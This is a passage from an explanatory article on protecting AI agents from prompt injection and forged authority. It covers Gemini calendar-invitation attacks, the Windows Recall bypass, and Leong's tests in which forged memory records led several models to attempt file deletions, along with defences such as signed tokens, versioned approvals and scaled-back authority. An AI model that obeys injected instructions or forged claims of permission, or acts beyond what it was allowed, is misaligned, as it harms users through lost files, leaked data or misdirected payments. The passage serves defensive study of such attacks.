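They class 2.4 or more as "very likely" and anything from 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely", so the defences appear to reduce the risk a great deal. But they didn't repeat the attacks with the defences in place, so the second column is a judgement of how hard the attack would become. The result is also close to the upper limit of "unlikely". If preparation took three weeks instead of several months, that factor would score 1, the average would rise to 1.33, and the remaining risk of an opened window would be high instead of medium.

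### Google's fixes

The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025. In a statement that June, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the techniques working. Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software that looks for injected instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes two further layers, one that reminds the model to keep to the user's task and one that notifies users when Gemini has blocked something.

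Of these fixes, confirmations are the most similar to a sensor gate. Gemini may show a confirmation prompt before it deletes a calendar event, and a company could require a face check to answer it. The face check would stop a housemate from answering, but the owner could notice an injected instruction only by reading the prompt's description of the action.

Google has kept adding defences. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. He describes a central policy engine that controls when Gemini must ask for confirmation and which tools it may use one after another. Staff can change these rules quickly, without retraining a model. Google also simulates attacks with and without each defence. It reports that training has made Gemini better at ignoring injected instructions,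 but Gavish gives no success rates.

Researchers at the security company Miggo found that a calendar invitation could make Gemini copy private meeting details into a new event visible to the attacker, according to Android Authority. Meanwhile, Gemini gave the user a harmless reply. Google added further protections after Miggo reported the problem.

### Recall after Windows Hello

Recall saves screenshots on a Windows computer every few seconds so the user can later search for something they saw. The screenshots may include emails, private messages and web pages. Microsoft postponed the feature in June 2024 after security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that an attacker could read its unencrypted database. In April 2025, Microsoft released a redesigned version that users have to turn on. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run the current version, according to GeekWire (2026).

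The redesigned Recall encrypts the pictures and processes them in a protected part of the computer's memory. To search them, the user has to pass a Windows Hello face or fingerprint check, with a PIN as a fallback. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) states that access expires after a time, which "restricts attempts by latent malware" to benefit from the user's check.

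In March 2026, Hagenah reported that a program could still copy Recall's data by waiting until the real user passes Windows Hello. His tool copies the decrypted pictures, the text in them and details such as when Recall saved them. It needs only the ability to run in the user's account, not administrator rights, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The weakness was that Recall sends decrypted material to an unprotected program for display. Hagenah found no fault in the encryption or the protected memory. He also reported that a program could read some pictures and details, and delete Recall's data, without any Windows Hello check.

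Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of ...". David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, said Hagenah's findings "do not represent a bypass of a security boundary", and that time limits and limits on repeated requests reduce the harm from malicious queries. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes both his statement and Hagenah's view that "the trust boundary ends too early".

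Microsoft is right that it already treated the display program as untrusted in its 2024 description, and that an attacker first has to get malware onto the computer. But Microsoft also said in that description that only what the user requests leaves the protected memory. Hagenah's result suggests that Recall can't reliably distinguish the user's requests from those of another program in the same account. A time limit is also weak protection if a program can copy the whole history in one session, as iTnews reports, because somebody who unlocks Recall to find a recipe may then expose everything else it has saved.

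An agent that pays bills could have the same fault as Recall, which isn't an agent. If the owner's face unlocks the whole bank account for ten minutes, any software that can send requests through the agent can use the account during that time.

### A passed check as text, and as a rule

After the phone accepts the owner's face, the system can send signed proof to the payment software, which checks the signature, payee and amount and refuses anything that doesn't match. Or it can add a sentence to the AI model's input stating that the owner has passed the check, and leave the model to decide what that permits.

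A sentence in the model's instructions is easier to add than a signature check in the payment software, but it is much weaker. The model reads its instructions, the owner's request, its stored memories and the builder's invoice as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, but whoever writes the invoice can still write that the owner has approved it. Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that a model can't verify such a claim from the text alone. The payment software can verify it by checking the signature, which a fraudster can't produce by copying the words.

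Rules given to a model as text have the same weakness. Guerin and Guerin note that a model may ignore an instruction not to use destructive tools because of a prompt injection or its own mistake. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that tested 12 defences built into models or into the filters around them. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past all 12 and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

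KAIJU, the system whose execution gate could keep a drone out of restricted airspace, enforces its rules in compiled code. It reports refusals to the model only as tool failures, so the model can't learn the rules by trial and error. But KAIJU responds to failures by trying again, sometimes with a different tool. The gate therefore has to cover every tool that could produce the same result, or the system might get around a refusal without anyone intending it.

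### Forged authority records

Leong tested how models respond when they have to judge a claim of authority by themselves. A simulated file assistant had one stored record with an instruction to preserve some files and another with a forged claim of authority to order their deletion. Across 150 trials per model, the forged claim raised the share of trials with an attempted deletion from 0% to 100% for GPT-4.1-mini, from 36% to 100% for GPT-5.1, and from 62% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

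These are worst-case figures from an artificial test. The assistant's main instructions didn't forbid deletion, the forged record named the folder to delete, and there were no real files. All three models date from 2025, and later models from the same companies tended to resist. The result also depended heavily on wording. Across 50 other forged records and 29 models, the average deletion rate was 1.2% counting only deletions that named the protected folder, 12.9% when also counting deletions of a larger folder containing it, and 20.2% counting all deletions. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, published in October 2026, that corrects several claims in the first version.

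The claim of authority may matter less than the 100% figures suggest. In a related test of ten models, every model deleted files in at least 71 of 150 trials after a casual request from a colleague that gave a reason but claimed no authority. Models in this set-up were liable to act on almost any plausible note in their memory.

A smaller test more closely resembles an agent receiving a false message that a check has passed. The assistant's instructions allowed it only to read files, and the user asked it to delete some. When a stored record contained a claim that the assistant's permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini tried to delete the files in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5, the newest model, in none. No model tried to delete them without that claim. A household can't tell from 50 trials how GPT-5.5 would respond to a differently worded claim.

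### What checks outside the model stopped

Leong also built two checks that don't depend on the model's judgement. The first rejects any stored record without a valid, recent signature. The second requires a token for each deletion. Ordinary software issues each token for one folder and never shows it to the model. The table gives the combined results for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were tested on real files in an isolated system.

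| What the test tried | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, out-of-date, reused or unsigned records | 750 trials | All rejected before the model read them |
| Deletions outside the permitted folder | 83 attempts | All blocked |
| Deletions inside the permitted folder, prompted by hostile text | 42 trials | Files deleted in 31 |
| Deletions that the owner had approved | 150 trials | Files deleted in 120 |

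The perfect score in the first row shows that the code works as designed. Leong didn't test the checks against a determined attacker, who might try to steal the signing key, so the score doesn't measure how well they would resist one.

The result in the second row depended on checking where each file path led. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led outside it through a link. A check of the path alone would have allowed all 34. The equivalent mistake in a payment would be checking that the payee's name is the builder's but not whose account receives the money.

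The third row shows the main limit of such checks. They applied their rules correctly but still let the attacker's request through in 74% of trials, because a trusted program had signed the hostile text without evaluating its contents, and the deletions were within the token's scope. When Leong allowed the models longer replies, approved deletions rose from 120 to 144 of 150, and harmful ones from 31 to 36 of 42.

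The most direct remedy is to narrow the agent's permission, such as through the limits in a signed mandate. If a bill-paying agent had a token that allowed only one payment of up to $900 to the builder's account, an injected instruction couldn't make it pay a fraudster, though it might still make it pay the builder too early.

### Information that can't give permission

An agent has to read untrusted material to be useful, so telling it to ignore all such material wouldn't work. Zhou and Zhang instead propose that an agent may use information to make a decision without treating that information as authority to act. In their example, an assistant prepares a report and sends it to an approved recipient. A document may supply facts for the report, and a trusted directory may supply the recipient's address, but neither gives the assistant permission to send the report to anyone else.

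Under this rule, Gemini could read a meeting's start time from an invitation, but the invitation couldn't cause it to open a window. Nassi and colleagues suggest a similar rule, which requires the user's confirmation before the assistant acts on outside material. They also suggest running a request twice, once with the outside material and once without it, and checking with the user when the results differ. Either rule would probably have stopped the window from opening. But both would also interrupt legitimate requests that depend on the calendar, such as "if my first meeting is cancelled, turn the heating on later".

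Zhou and Zhang survey other people's systems and report no tests of their own. One system in the survey, ToolFence, checks the source of sensitive details in a request, such as the account number in a payment. Guerin and Guerin describe another system, CaMeL, which prevents untrusted material from changing the steps an agent takes. It could provide provable guarantees on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection. Such a guarantee is much stronger than a low rate of successful attacks, but it doesn't cover the remaining 23% of tasks.

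False information can also do harm even if it contains no instruction. If a fraudster changes the account number on the builder's invoice, an agent may follow all its rules and still send $900 to the wrong person. The agent has to get the account number from a source the owner trusts, such as a list of saved payees, and whoever maintains that list has to keep fraudsters from changing it.

### Checking again when the action takes effect

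An approval can be genuine and still be out of date. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes giving the agent's current authority a version number and attaching that number to every approval. The software that carries out the action accepts an approval only if:

version on the approval = current version

In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which changes the version to 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it and requires a new approval. The same method would stop a payment that the owner approved and later disputed, if the dispute changed the version number.

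Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios in one trading system with a simulated broker. In these tests, the software rejected out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. Shajari didn't use a real exchange or measure how often a real agent would act on an old approval.

The method can still fail if something changes between the last check and the action. To prevent that, the system that carries out the action has to check the version in the same step. A household's software could do this for its own smart lock, but a bank may not use the household's version numbers. The method also fails if a change never reaches the software, as when the owner disputes the bill by phone and doesn't tell the agent.

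Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey also recheck the target of the action. ZTAC identifies the exact object an action will affect, then confirms at the moment of use that the action reaches that object. SUDP gives the owner's credentials to a separate custodian, which carries out only the operation the owner approved. This protects the credentials from a misdirected agent, but only if the agent has no other way to make the payment.

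### Less authority when the evidence weakens

Shajari's system also reduces what an agent may do when there is less reason to trust it. The owner or company sets a maximum, and the agent's current authority depends on evidence such as test results and security checks. Evidence e counts at time t only if it is both valid and relevant to the current situation, X:

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X)

For example, a test may show that a trading agent works well in calm markets. If prices swing wildly, the test result is still genuine but no longer applies. The system might then lower the agent's limits, require a person to approve each trade, or restrict the agent to making recommendations. The system can restore the agent's authority when new evidence justifies it, but never above the maximum.

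A household could treat a face check as one of several pieces of evidence. In this invented example, the owner has set a limit of $1,000 a day.

| Current evidence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Face check in the last five minutes, agent unchanged | Pay up to $1,000 |
| Face check this morning, agent unchanged | Pay up to $100 to saved payees |
| Agent's AI model replaced since its last safety test | Prepare payments for the owner to approve |
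| Owner has reported the phone lost | Nothing |

A face match doesn't show whether the agent still works as it did when the owner set it up. Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't automatically keep its old permissions after it has changed through learning or an update to its memory or tools.

In the trading tests, authority fell and recovered as the scripts required, and irrelevant changes didn't affect it. The tests can't show whether the limits were well chosen or whether the system would detect real evidence of trouble in time. Shajari also cautions that writing a requirement into the system doesn't protect anyone if software can't reliably observe whether the agent meets it.

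Prompt injection is hard to detect this way. When Gemini read the researchers' invitations, the owner, phone and assistant had not changed. A system relying on those signals would have had no basis for reducing Gemini's authority before the window opened, unless a detector had recognised the injected instruction.
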